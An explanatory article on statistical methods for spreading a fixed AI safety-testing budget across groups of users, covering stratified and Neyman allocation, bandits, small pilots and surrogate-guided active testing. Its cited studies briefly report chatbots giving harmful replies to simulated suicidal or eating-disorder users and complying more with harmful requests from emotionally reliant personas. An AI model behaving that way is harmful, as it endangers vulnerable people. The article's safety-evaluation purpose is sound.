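# Dividing a fixed safety-testing budget among groups of users with adaptive and sequential methods

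## What is a test run, and what can a fixed budget of them buy?

Safety testing of an AI assistant consists largely of holding conversations with it and counting how many go wrong. Developers, regulators and outside researchers all do this, often with a second language model playing the user. Each conversation takes computing time to run and effort to judge. An assistant can be safe with nearly everyone and still fail with a few kinds of people, such as those in a suicidal crisis or recovering from an eating disorder, and a tester who draws users at random will seldom encounter them. The tester therefore has to decide how many conversations to run with each group of users, and whether to change that division as results come in. Statisticians worked on both decisions long before language models existed, in sampling theory, bandit problems (explained below) and sequential testing, which concerns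 when to stop.

### Runs, failures and strata

A *run* is one test conversation or graded task with the system under test. A *grader*, either a person or another model, marks each run as safe or unsafe, and a run marked unsafe is a *failure*. The *budget* is the fixed number of runs available, or their fixed total cost.

A measured failure rate depends heavily on the grader's threshold for failure. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play suicidal users in 960 conversations of 20 turns each with public chatbots, while another model, GPT-5.4, flagged harmful behaviour in the replies. Claude Sonnet 5 was flagged at least once in 46.7% of its conversations and at least five times in 10.0%, and either figure could be reported as its failure rate. The grader can also be wrong. Six outside experts rated the definitions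 in the grading rubric, but that does not check GPT-5.4's verdicts on the transcripts. Defining a failure as whatever the grader marks is a convention that hides the grader's errors without removing them.

A *user profile* describes the person in whose name the run takes place: age, health, state of mind, income and whatever else may bear on safety. Testers sort the profiles into non-overlapping groups, called *strata* (singular *stratum*). Each stratum has a *population weight*, the share of real use that it stands for, and the weights sum to one. If stratum *h* has weight *w*ₕ and failure rate *p*ₕ, the *overall failure rate* is the weighted average

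*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

for *k* strata. The weights have to come from outside the test, for instance from usage records or surveys. Without them, an average over test runs describes the test set and nothing more. Liao and colleagues kept exactly ten conversations for every combination of chatbot configuration, persona and stage of crisis. That is a sensible way to compare chatbots, but real users do not arrive in equal tens.

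### How far failure depends on the user

The same answer can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. In *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected advice on health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A grader rated each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once without knowing anything about the user and once with the user's profile. For highly vulnerable users, the rating was 5 ("safe") without the profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it.

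An earlier version of the paper, *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, gives the example of a request for help with getting in shape before a big event. The answer recommends a moderate calorie deficit, which is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the user profiles, at low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5's health advice scored 5.1 from the uninformed grader. The informed grader gave it 5.4 for low-vulnerability users, 4.5 for medium and 3.0 for high. So an uninformed rating is slightly too low for the least vulnerable users and much too high for the most vulnerable.

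The grader was OpenAI's o3 model, which Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate against human judges. They advise caution about the exact size of the drop. One could also doubt the drop itself, because a grader that has just read a list of someone's troubles may mark down almost any advice. The drop appeared for all three models in both domains, but o3 graded all six results, so their agreement does not rule this out.

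In a further experiment, the researchers added to the prompts the facts that users say they would disclose and, separately, the facts that professionals consider relevant to safety. Neither addition closed the gap. A tester therefore has to give the user's profile directly to the grader, regardless of what the simulated user mentions.

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the same dependence on a larger scale. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven domains: life, education, relationships, health, social matters, finance and career. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of up to ten attributes, and the tested model answers the question once with the profile and once without it. The grader receives the profile both times. Across six models, the average safety score was 2.79 out of 5 without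 the profile and 4.00 with it, so a good part of the shortfall came from the models not knowing whom they were answering. Scores from the grader, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.92 with those of human annotators on a sample of 350 cases. The tested models are now old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems.

PENGUIN also suggests how to draw strata. When Wu and colleagues revealed one attribute at a time, learning the user's emotional state or mental health raised the scores much more than learning some other attributes did. Dividing users by state of mind may therefore separate safe from unsafe cases better than many alternatives. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment measured how much a model gains from knowing an attribute, and failure rates may not vary with the same attributes.

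*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on another benchmark, U-SafeBench, using requests that are harmless from most people but dangerous from a particular person. For example, asking for the best way to start a fire quickly is dangerous when the person has a record of arson. The benchmark has over 150 user profiles, built from medical conditions and criminal records. The tested model receives the profile along with the request, and a safe model should refuse. The benchmark also includes 429 requests paired with ordinary profiles, because a model that refuses everybody would otherwise get a perfect score. In the paper's first version, which covered 18 models and 1,507 harmful requests, the average refusal rate was 18.6%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 63.8%. The researchers chose these harmful cases because they were dangerous,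 so the average failure rate of over 80% does not measure how often real users meet a failure.

Persona studies from 2026 come closer to comparing groups within one system. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had simulated users from five high-risk groups talk to the companion app Replika. Personas with an eating disorder received harmful replies more than three times as often as those with an anxiety disorder, and personas with depression or post-traumatic stress fell in between. These figures are shares of single replies, so they cannot be compared with rates for whole conversations. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that remember earlier chats. The assistants' compliance with harmful requests rose most for a persona who relies on the assistant emotionally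 and only slightly for one whose chats are about daily routine.

The companion apps Character.AI and Replika are exceptions to this pattern. In the conversations that Liao and colleagues collected, they drew five or more flags in 77% to 93% of cases, depending on the configuration, and did worse than the general-purpose models for every persona at both stages of crisis. When a system fails with nearly everyone, a tester will find failures however they divide the runs. Dividing the budget carefully is worthwhile when failures are rare overall but common in a few groups.

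### A running example

The table below describes such a system, using invented numbers. The tester has 1,000 runs to divide among five strata, the fifth of which could be people in acute crisis. Each of the last three columns gives the number of runs in each stratum, with the expected number of failures in brackets.

**Invented example: three ways to divide 1,000 runs**

| Stratum | Population weight | True failure rate | In proportion to weight | Equal shares | All to stratum 5 |
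|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1% | 700 (7) | 200 (2) | 0 (0) |
| 2 | 0.15 | 2% | 150 (3) | 200 (4) | 0 (0) |
| 3 | 0.10 | 5% | 100 (5) | 200 (10) | 0 (0) |
| 4 | 0.04 | 10% | 40 (4) | 200 (20) | 0 (0) |
| 5 | 0.01 | 30% | 10 (3) | 200 (60) | 1,000 (300) |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.2% overall | 1,000 (22) | 1,000 (96) | 1,000 (300) |

The overall rate of 2.2% is the weighted average from the formula above: 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 percentage points. The fifth stratum has by far the highest failure rate but accounts for only 14% of failures in real use. The first stratum has the lowest rate but accounts for 32%, because most users are in it.

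The assistant is the same in every column, but 1,000 runs find 22, 96 or 300 failures depending on how they are divided among the user groups. A raw count of failures therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the allocation.

### Four aims that pull apart

Which column is best depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester wants to estimate the overall failure rate, large strata should get many runs, because errors in their rates change the average most. A simple method is to allocate runs in proportion to each stratum's weight. Neyman allocation refines this by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the stratum's outcomes.

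The proportional column gives the small strata too few runs, with only ten for the fifth. The standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* independent runs, is the usual measure of chance error in an estimated rate. For a true failure rate of 30%, it is 14.5 percentage points with ten runs and 3.2 points with 200. With ten runs, there is also a 3% chance that all of them pass, which would give the most dangerous stratum an estimated failure rate of zero.

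A tester may instead want to estimate every stratum's rate equally well, for example because each group deserves protection whatever its size. If that means the same standard error in percentage points, runs should be proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), and the fifth stratum gets 557 of them. If it means the same error relative to the rate, runs should be proportional to (1 − *p*)/*p*, and the first stratum gets 555, because a 1% rate takes many runs to estimate with a small relative error. Equal shares are a reasonable compromise for a tester who does not yet know the rates, though they meet neither definition exactly.

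Developers who want to repair the assistant often have a third aim, to find as many failures as possible. In the example, that means sending every run to the fifth stratum. But the 300 failures may well be variations on a few faults, and the tester learns nothing about the other four strata.

A regulator might only need to identify the strata above a limit, say 8%. The fifth stratum is so far above it that a few runs are nearly enough to show this, but the fourth, at 10%, is hard to distinguish from one that complies. A rough rule is to make the number of runs in each stratum proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *L*)², where *L* is the limit. This puts 777 of the 1,000 runs into the fourth stratum, and even then the gap of two points is slightly less than two standard errors.

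**The invented example again: how each aim would divide the runs**

| Aim | Stratum 1 | Stratum 2 | Stratum 3 | Stratum 4 | Stratum 5 | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate (simple proportional choice) | 700 | 150 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 22 |
| Every stratum, same error in percentage points | 26 | 52 | 126 | 239 | 557 | 199 |
| Every stratum, same error relative to its rate | 555 | 275 | 107 | 50 | 13 | 25 |
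| As many failures as possible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Strata above a limit of 8% | 7 | 19 | 182 | 777 | 15 | 92 |

No row is close to all the others, so a tester with several aims has to rank those aims or split the budget among them. Every row except the first uses the true failure rates, which the tester is trying to find out.

### Learning the rates while spending the budget

The obvious response to this circularity is *adaptive allocation*, which means using earlier results to choose where the next run goes. When the aim is to find failures, this is a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with different, unknown chances of paying out, and each pull gives information only about the arm pulled. The gambler must repeatedly choose between the arm that looks best so far and others that may turn out to be better.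 In safety testing, each stratum is an arm, each run is a pull, and a failure is the payout. A *bandit algorithm* is a rule for making these choices. Thompson sampling, for example, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Adaptive allocation can also bias the failure rates that a tester computes afterwards, making them too high or too low on average.

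Suppose the tester in the running example begins with ten runs in each stratum. In roughly one case out of five, the fourth stratum will by chance show at least as many failures as the fifth. If the tester then committed the remaining 950 runs to the fourth, they would find about 95 more failures, compared with about 285 if they had chosen the fifth.

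## How should runs be divided to estimate the overall failure rate?

The tester who picked the wrong stratum based that choice on ten runs. Before considering how to learn each stratum's failure rate, suppose the tester already knows these rates and wants only a precise estimate of the overall rate.

### The stratified estimator

Let *n*ₕ be the number of runs in stratum *h*, and let p̂ₕ be the share of those runs that failed. The *stratified estimator*, p̂, is the previous section's weighted average with these shares in place of the true failure rates.

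The population weights determine how much each stratum counts, however many runs it received. So the estimator is right on average under any division that the tester fixes in advance, provided that every stratum gets at least one run and that the runs are independent random draws from the stratum's users. The division changes only the chance error. A single run in stratum *h* has variance σₕ² = *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ), and the variance of the estimator is

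Var(p̂) = *w*₁²σ₁²/*n*₁ + *w*₂²σ₂²/*n*₂ + … + *w*ₖ²σₖ²/*n*ₖ

The standard error is the square root of this sum.

With runs allocated in proportion to weight, the variance is the weighted average of the σₕ², divided by the total number of runs *n*. *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods* (Jourdain and Etoré, 2007) shows that drawing users at random without strata adds the weighted average of (*p*ₕ − *p*)², also divided by *n*. Proportional allocation is therefore never worse than ignoring the strata. In the running example, it lowers the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.45 percentage points. The strata differ greatly in their failure rates, but these differences account for less than 6% of the variance of a single run, and the rest comes from chance within each group. Strata that separate failures from passes more sharply, such as those built from a cheaper model's predictions,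 would reduce the standard error more.

### Neyman allocation

One more run in stratum *h* lowers the variance by about (*w*ₕσₕ/*n*ₕ)². If this quantity is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a run from the second to the first improves the estimate. The best division is the one where no such move helps, so *w*ₕσₕ/*n*ₕ has to be the same everywhere:

*n*ₕ = *n* × *w*ₕσₕ / (*w*₁σ₁ + … + *w*ₖσₖ)

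This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It gives the smallest possible variance, (*w*₁σ₁ + … + *w*ₖσₖ)²/*n*.

In the running example, the five standard deviations are about 0.10, 0.14, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.46. Multiplying them by the weights gives 0.0696, 0.0210, 0.0218, 0.0120 and 0.0046, which add up to 0.129. The first stratum therefore gets 0.0696/0.129 of the 1,000 runs, or 540. The standard error of the overall rate is 0.129/√1,000, or 0.41 percentage points.

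**Invented example: precision of five ways to divide 1,000 runs**

| Division | Stratum 1 | Stratum 2 | Stratum 3 | Stratum 4 | Stratum 5 | Standard error of the overall rate (points) | Largest standard error in any stratum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 540 | 163 | 169 | 93 | 35 | 0.41 | 7.7 |
| Neyman with at least 100 per stratum | 496 | 149 | 155 | 100 | 100 | 0.42 | 4.6 |
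| In proportion to weight | 700 | 150 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.45 | 14.5 |
| Equal shares | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.54 | 3.2 |
| Same error in every stratum | 26 | 52 | 126 | 239 | 557 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Neyman allocation improves on proportional allocation by only 0.04 points. A tester using proportional allocation would need about 1,220 runs to match it. The gain depends on how much σ varies from user to user, and σ varies much less than the failure rate. The rate is 30 times higher in the fifth stratum than in the first, but σ is only 4.6 times higher. Also, 70% of users belong to the first stratum and so share one value of σ.

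Equal shares do worse because they take runs from the first stratum, whose errors carry a weight of 0.70. With 200 runs instead of 540, that stratum produces 82% of the variance. But equal shares give a lower variance than proportional ones when the smaller strata are noisy enough, and Hait (2026) gives the exact condition in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*. For example, if 60% of users have a failure rate of 1% and the other 40% have a rate of 50%, an equal split gives a variance 18% lower than a 60 to 40 split.

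A small calculation shows how much a tester loses by missing the optimum. If *n*ₕ* is the Neyman number for stratum *h*, the variance exceeds its minimum by the fraction

[(*n*₁ − *n*₁*)²/*n*₁ + … + (*n*ₖ − *n*ₖ*)²/*n*ₖ] / *n*

The number of runs actually made is in the denominator, so giving a stratum far too few runs does much more harm than giving it too many. This is why raising the two smallest strata to 100 runs each, as in the second row of the table, adds only 0.01 points to the standard error of the overall estimate. It also cuts the standard error in the fifth stratum from 7.7 points to 4.6.

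### When some runs cost more

A conversation with someone in crisis may take many more turns than a question about fire safety, so the tester's budget is an amount of money or computing time rather than a number of runs. If a run in stratum *h* costs *c*ₕ, its benefit per unit of cost is (*w*ₕσₕ/*n*ₕ)²/*c*ₕ. Making this equal across strata makes *n*ₕ proportional to *w*ₕσₕ/√*c*ₕ, a cost-adjusted rule that Hait presents as standard theory. Because of the square root, a stratum where runs cost four times as much gets half as many runs as it otherwise would, relative to the other strata.

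Suppose runs in the fifth stratum of the example cost four units each, all others cost one, and the budget is 1,000 units. The rule now gives the fifth stratum 17 runs, and the standard error of the overall rate is 0.42 points. Ignoring the costs and using the plain Neyman proportions would give a standard error of 0.43 points. Costs matter more when the expensive strata are also large.

### Equal precision in every stratum

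Dividing the runs in proportion to σₕ² gives every stratum's rate the same standard error, 1.9 points in the example, but ignores the population weights. The estimate of the overall rate is therefore imprecise, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The first stratum has only 26 runs, and a single failure among them raises the estimate of the overall rate by 2.7 points, more than the true rate of 2.2%. Matching the precision of Neyman allocation for the overall rate would take nearly 12 times the budget.

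Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, developed a method that learns this kind of allocation as results come in. When a language model grades the same answer several times, its scores differ, and they vary much more for some answers than for others. The method divides a fixed number of queries among prompt-answer pairs to keep the largest error in any pair's average score as small as possible. Each pair corresponds to a stratum.

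When the variances σ² are known, the algorithm ROBIN sends each query to the pair with the largest σ²/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries that pair has already received. This makes the number of queries per pair proportional to σ². With high probability, the largest error is then at most about √(Σσ²/*B*) times a logarithmic factor, where Σσ² is the sum of the variances and *B* is the total number of queries. ROBIN-HOOD, the version for unknown variances, first queries every pair equally often. It then follows the same rule with a deliberately high estimate of each variance, so that a pair whose early results understate its variance still gets more queries. Its error bound is of the same order.

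Saha and colleagues tested the algorithms on 1,000 prompts with answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human ratings. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-4.1 nano, rated each answer 30 times on each of four qualities, and the algorithms drew from these stored ratings. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, the largest error after 50,000 queries was 0.413 with equal allocation and 0.265 with ROBIN-HOOD. Equal allocation still had an error of 0.291 after 100,000 queries. Saha and colleagues conclude that ROBIN-HOOD saves about half the queries. Their results support this in four of the eight combinations of model and quality. In the other four, ROBIN-HOOD at 50,000 queries was somewhat worse than equal allocation at 100,000, although it always beat equal allocation at the same budget.

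The length of the warm-up is a weak point. The experiments used about 20 queries per pair, based on a parameter that Saha and colleagues tuned on the same experiments. With about half that warm-up, the error stopped falling, and by 50,000 queries the advantage over equal allocation had vanished. The proof assumes a much longer warm-up of 16 log(4*KB*/δ) queries for each of *K* pairs, where *B* is the total budget and δ is the accepted probability of error. For five strata, 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, that comes to 206 runs per stratum, or 1,030 in total. This exceeds the budget, so a safety tester could still use the method but without its guarantee.

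### Learning the standard deviations

All these rules depend on σ. The simplest way to estimate it is to make a first batch of runs, called a *pilot*, and put the resulting estimate of each σₕ into Neyman's formula. The classical two-step procedure then discards the pilot runs. Jourdain and Etoré considered this wasteful, and proposed updating the division in stages and using every run in the final estimate. The first stage treats all strata as equally variable. At each later stage, the tester re-estimates every σₕ from all the runs so far, makes at least one run in every stratum, and divides the rest in proportion to *w*ₕ times the estimated σₕ. A second version also accounts for the runs each stratum already has, and its proportions settled faster in their test.

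Jourdain and Etoré proved that the proportions converge to Neyman's and that the variance approaches the smallest possible value. The proof depends on the compulsory run per stage, which keeps any stratum from dropping out for good after an unlucky start. Their largest gains came from pricing financial options with a million simulated draws in 100 strata. For put options (the right to sell at a set price), the variance was 58 to 249 times lower than with proportional allocation. About 90% of the strata in the case they examined showed no variation at all, so proportional allocation had wasted most of its draws on them. In a simpler example with ten equal strata of a normal distribution, the gain was about 17% after they counted the extra computing time. The running example is closer to the normal distribution case.

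Carpentier and Munos's algorithm MC-UCB updates after every run. *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (2012) describes a version that starts with two runs in each stratum. Each later run goes to the stratum with the largest value of (*w*ₕ/*n*ₕ)(σ̂ₕ + *A*/√*n*ₕ), where σ̂ₕ is the current estimate of σₕ. The term *A*/√*n*ₕ is a bonus that shrinks as a stratum gets more runs. It serves the same purpose as the compulsory runs in Jourdain and Etoré's method, because it keeps a stratum's score positive even when its estimated σ is zero.

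With small budgets, the bonus can outweigh the data. For 1,000 runs, five strata and an error probability of 5%, the formula makes *A* at least 7. After 540 runs in the first stratum of the example, the bonus would still be 0.3, or three times the true σ. When the bonus dominates, the rule assigns runs roughly in proportion to *w*ₕ to the power of two thirds, whatever the results. In the example, the strata would get about 545, 195, 150, 80 and 30 runs. This is almost exactly Neyman allocation and has the same standard error of 0.41 points, but the match is luck, because the smaller strata happen to be the riskier ones.

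### The trouble with small pilots

A pilot of ten runs per stratum, taken from a budget of 1,000, can be too small for Neyman's formula. In the running example, the most likely pilot result is no failures in the first three strata, one in the fourth and three in the fifth. The estimated σ is then zero in the first three strata, which contain 95% of users. Applied literally, the formula sends all 950 remaining runs to the fourth and fifth strata and leaves the others with ten runs each. A division like this has a standard error of 2.4 points, against 0.45 for proportional allocation with no pilot. The estimate would come out near 0.7%, a third of the true rate, but the tester would not notice the error because the calculated standard error would be only about 0.05 points.

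Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, compared Neyman allocation based on a pilot with an equal split between a treated group and a control group. They kept the pilot small while letting the main experiment grow, so the estimates of σ stayed noisy. For normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, Neyman allocation is worse whenever the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range is 0.81 to 1.23. Neyman allocation can at best halve the variance relative to an equal split, but there is no limit to how much it can increase the variance. In ten completed trials from a registry of economics experiments, Cai and Rafi found that the two groups often had very similar variances, so an adaptive design would probably not have helped.

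Cai and Rafi compare against an equal split between two groups, so their numbers do not carry over directly to five strata of unequal weight. Rare failures also widen the dangerous range, so the running example may not be safe even though its standard deviations differ by a factor of up to 4.6. In Cai and Rafi's large-pilot approximation, the width of that range depends on the kurtosis of the outcomes, which measures how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 98 for a failure rate of 1%. If both groups fail 1% of the time, the approximation implies that the pilot needs nearly 50 times as many runs to be as safe as with normal outcomes.

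*When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the damage to trusting an estimated σ that is too small, not to a large population variance. The formula for a missed optimum leads to the same conclusion. An estimate that is too high wastes some runs, whereas one close to zero leaves a stratum with far too few.

### Keeping the estimates away from zero

The tester can keep every estimated σ above zero by adding half a failure and half a pass to each stratum's pilot count before calculating σ. With the most likely pilot result, the strata then receive 674, 145, 96, 63 and 22 runs, which gives a standard error of 0.43 points. This correction recovers about half of the small gain that would come from knowing the true σ values, and it prevents the severe error that a zero estimate can cause. Cai and Rafi tested similar corrections that move the allocation towards an equal split, and one of them gave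 the best balance between avoiding poor allocations and gaining precision in their simulations.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the small-pilot objection with a more elaborate method that pools the evidence from all parts of the pilot. The aim is to estimate a model's average score on a benchmark whose tasks all count equally and whose outcomes vary from run to run. Each task gets the same small number of pilot runs. A Bayesian model then assumes that the tasks' success rates come from one common distribution and infers its centre and spread from the whole pilot. If most tasks are nearly always or nearly never solved, a task with four successes out of four is probably easy and needs few further runs. If success rates cluster in the middle, four out of four is more likely to be chance. The task's estimated variance stays positive in either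 case. Neyman allocation then divides the rest of the budget, with at least one new run per task.

Shen and colleagues also use the pilot runs in the final estimate without biasing it. They take a weighted average of the pilot's estimate and the second batch's estimate, and they choose the weight before testing begins. If the weight depended on the pilot's results, as it does when a tester pools all the runs of a task, the final estimate could be biased.

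They replayed the method on 107 combinations of a benchmark and a model, using success rates they had estimated from 1,024 responses per task. The table compares each method's average variance with that of equal repetition. "Plain Neyman" uses the raw pilot counts. It had an unfair advantage because they tuned its pilot size afterwards on the same data used for the comparison. The independent method, which had a similar advantage, keeps every estimate above zero but treats each task separately.

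**Average variance in the tests by Shen and colleagues, with equal repetition as 100%**

| Runs per task | Plain Neyman | Independent estimates above zero | Pooled estimates | True success rates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 81.9% | 80.1% | 39.9% |
| 32 | 91.9% | 74.2% | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| 64 | 91.5% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 39.3% |

Pooling reduced the variance by 12.8% to 33.6%, and plain Neyman by only 5.7% to 8.5%. To avoid false zeros, plain Neyman had to use 51 to 59 of the 64 runs per task for the pilot, which left few to allocate. The pooled method needed only 16 or 17. Most of the improvement at the larger budgets comes from avoiding zeros, since the independent method is within about a percentage point of the pooled one at 32 and 64 runs. Because the failure rates weren't known in advance, pooling captured only about a fifth of the possible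 gain at eight runs per task, as the last column shows.

One combination did worse than equal repetition, by at most 2.4%. In that case, 96 of 100 tasks had success rates below 0.2 or above 0.8, and a short pilot could not show which of them were noisy. Safety tests resemble this case more than the average one, because failure rates are usually close to zero. A tester with five strata also has far fewer groups to pool than Shen and colleagues, who had 19 to 100 tasks, and may have drawn the strata because they expect the rates to differ. For such a tester, adding half a failure and half a pass is probably nearly as good as pooling.

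Waiting for the pilot also takes time. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, a full stop between pilot and main batch lengthened testing by 11% to 34%, not counting the time for grading. Starting runs that would probably be needed before the pilot had finished reduced the delay to between 3% and 11%. Choosing every run separately is slower still, and in their comparison a rule of that kind, adapted from other work, ended with slightly larger errors than the two-batch method at all four budgets.

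### New cases or repeated ones

A benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so extra runs must repeat those tasks. When testing user groups, a tester can either give each run in a stratum a new user profile and request, or repeat an old case to see whether the system answers differently. A new case is better for estimating the stratum's failure rate whenever it uses no more of the budget than a repetition, because new cases average out both the differences between cases and the randomness of the system, while repetitions average out only the randomness.

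Repeating runs is useful when the cases are fixed and the tester has to report how precise the score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, considered 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. If the five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact average over all 4,400 planned runs. But the tester cannot know this without repeating some tasks. Cheng and colleagues therefore run each task once, repeat 220 randomly chosen tasks, and use the number of disagreements to calculate a confidence interval. Compared with drawing 1,100 runs at random from the full set, this gave a narrower interval for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The squared error of the estimate fell by a median of 87%.

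That second figure is much larger than anything in the running example, which follows from the variance formula. One run per task amounts to proportional allocation with every task as its own stratum. Coding tasks differ so much in difficulty that these strata remove most of the variance, whereas the five user groups remove less than 6%. Cheng and colleagues did not get narrower intervals in every setting. When one run consisted of up to two attempts by an AI agent, their main interval was narrower than the one from random sampling in only 6 of 144 comparisons. With paths of up to 1,000 responses, it was narrower in 27 of 528. They had to reserve enough budget to complete every path at its maximum length, so a tester of long conversations may not get the saving found with single answers.

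## Can a cheaper model show which cases are worth testing?

Most of the chance error in the running example arises within the five user groups, where users and their requests still differ in many ways. *Active testing* exploits these differences by using a *surrogate*, a cheaper model that scores every case before the expensive run.

### How active testing works

The method goes back to *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), which tried it mainly on image classifiers. In a safety test, the steps would be:

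1. The tester collects a pool of *N* untested cases, each a pair of user profile and scenario.
2. The surrogate predicts the loss on each case. Here the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so the prediction is a probability of failure.
3. The tester draws one case at random, with a probability proportional to its predicted loss, and records that probability.
4. The tester runs the case on the system, and the grader marks the result.
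5. The case leaves the pool. If the tester can afford it, they retrain the surrogate on the new result. They then return to step 2 until they have made *M* runs.
6. The tester averages the results, using weights that correct for the uneven selection.

The formula that scores the cases for step 3 is the *acquisition function*. The predicted loss is the usual choice, but there are others.

The final average estimates the pool's failure rate, so the tester still needs the population weights to assemble the pool or to reweight its cases.

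### Correcting for uneven selection

Without weights, the share of tested cases that fail is usually too high an estimate of the overall failure rate, because the tester has drawn cases that are likely to fail. Suppose a surrogate predicted the exact failure rate of each stratum in the running example. With 1,000 runs from a large pool, the tester would find about 76 failures, or 7.6%, although the true overall rate is 2.2%.

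Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a correction called the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE. It is the average of *v*ₘ*L*ₘ over the *M* runs, where *L*ₘ is the loss in run number *m* and the weight is

*v*ₘ = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1]

Here *q*ₘ is the probability that the tester drew that case from the *N* − *m* + 1 cases still in the pool. If every remaining case was equally likely, the square bracket is zero and the weight is 1. The weight is below 1 for a case that the surrogate made more likely to be drawn, and above 1 for one it made less likely. This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, which can also correct results from bandit algorithms.

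The fraction in front of the bracket is there because tested cases leave the pool. Weighting every result by 1/(*Nq*ₘ) would be correct only for the first draw. With the fraction, the expected weight is 1 at every step, which explains the word "levelled". The weights also move towards 1 as the budget approaches the size of the pool, because no correction is needed once every case has been tested.

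In a pool of four cases, one of which fails, the true failure rate is 0.25. The tester can run only one case, and the surrogate determines *q*, the probability of drawing the failing one. The weight simplifies to 1/(4*q*), so the estimate is 1/(4*q*) if the tester draws the failing case and zero otherwise. Its average is *q* × 1/(4*q*) = 0.25 for any *q* above zero. Its variance is (1/*q* − 1)/16, which falls as the surrogate gives the failing case a higher probability.

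**Invented example: one run from a pool of four cases, one of which fails**

| Surrogate | Probability of drawing the failing case | Estimate if drawn | Estimate otherwise | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform choice) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Good | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.027 |
| Misleading | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

The good surrogate cuts the variance to a seventh, and the misleading one triples it. Both estimates are unbiased, but a tester with the misleading surrogate would report a failure rate of zero nine times out of ten and 250% the rest of the time. If the other three cases share the remaining probability equally and the scores stay the same, a second run lowers the variance to 0.0625 with no surrogate, 0.005 with the good one and 0.21 with the misleading one, which is still higher than the variance after one run with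 no surrogate.

If a surrogate gave the failing case a selection probability of 1, the estimate would be exact. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the estimate is exact for any pool if the probabilities are proportional to the true losses. If the failing case had a probability of zero, the estimate would always be zero, and no weight could correct that. A tester therefore has to give every case some chance of selection instead of always running the highest-scoring one. A common safeguard is to set a minimum probability. If the minimum is a tenth of the uniform probability, weights can reach about ten. In a test of 1,000 runs from a much larger pool, one failure with that weight adds a percentage point to the estimate.

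Even a well-calibrated surrogate may not help. Kossen and colleagues treat the expected loss as the best achievable score for choosing cases, but with pass-or-fail results this is true only if the surrogate can distinguish individual failures from passes. If it predicts only each stratum's failure rate, drawing cases in proportion to that rate leaves the standard error in the running example at 0.46 points, the same as uniform choice, because the unequal weights cancel the benefit of finding more failures. Drawing cases in proportion to the square root of the predicted failure rate would give 0.41 points, the same as Neyman allocation. To do better, the surrogate must predict some of the differences between cases within a stratum.

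### From image classifiers to language models

On standard image datasets, Kossen and colleagues matched the precision of random selection with about a quarter to a half as many labelled images. Their surrogates in these tests were groups of neural networks of the same kind as the one being tested. Using the tested model as its own surrogate was less reliable, and for one network it did worse than random selection. A model that is confidently wrong gives its own mistakes a low score, so the tester rarely draws them. The best surrogate for that network was a random forest, a simple model built from decision trees, which was useful because it made different mistakes from the network.

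*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) made a major change by having the surrogate predict the loss on every case in the pool and averaging these predictions to get the estimate. The tester uses test results only to retrain the surrogate. Because the estimate uses no weights, the tester can choose cases by any rule, including a deterministic one. The paper's own rule, XWED, favors cases where the surrogate can still learn and the test result would affect the estimated loss.

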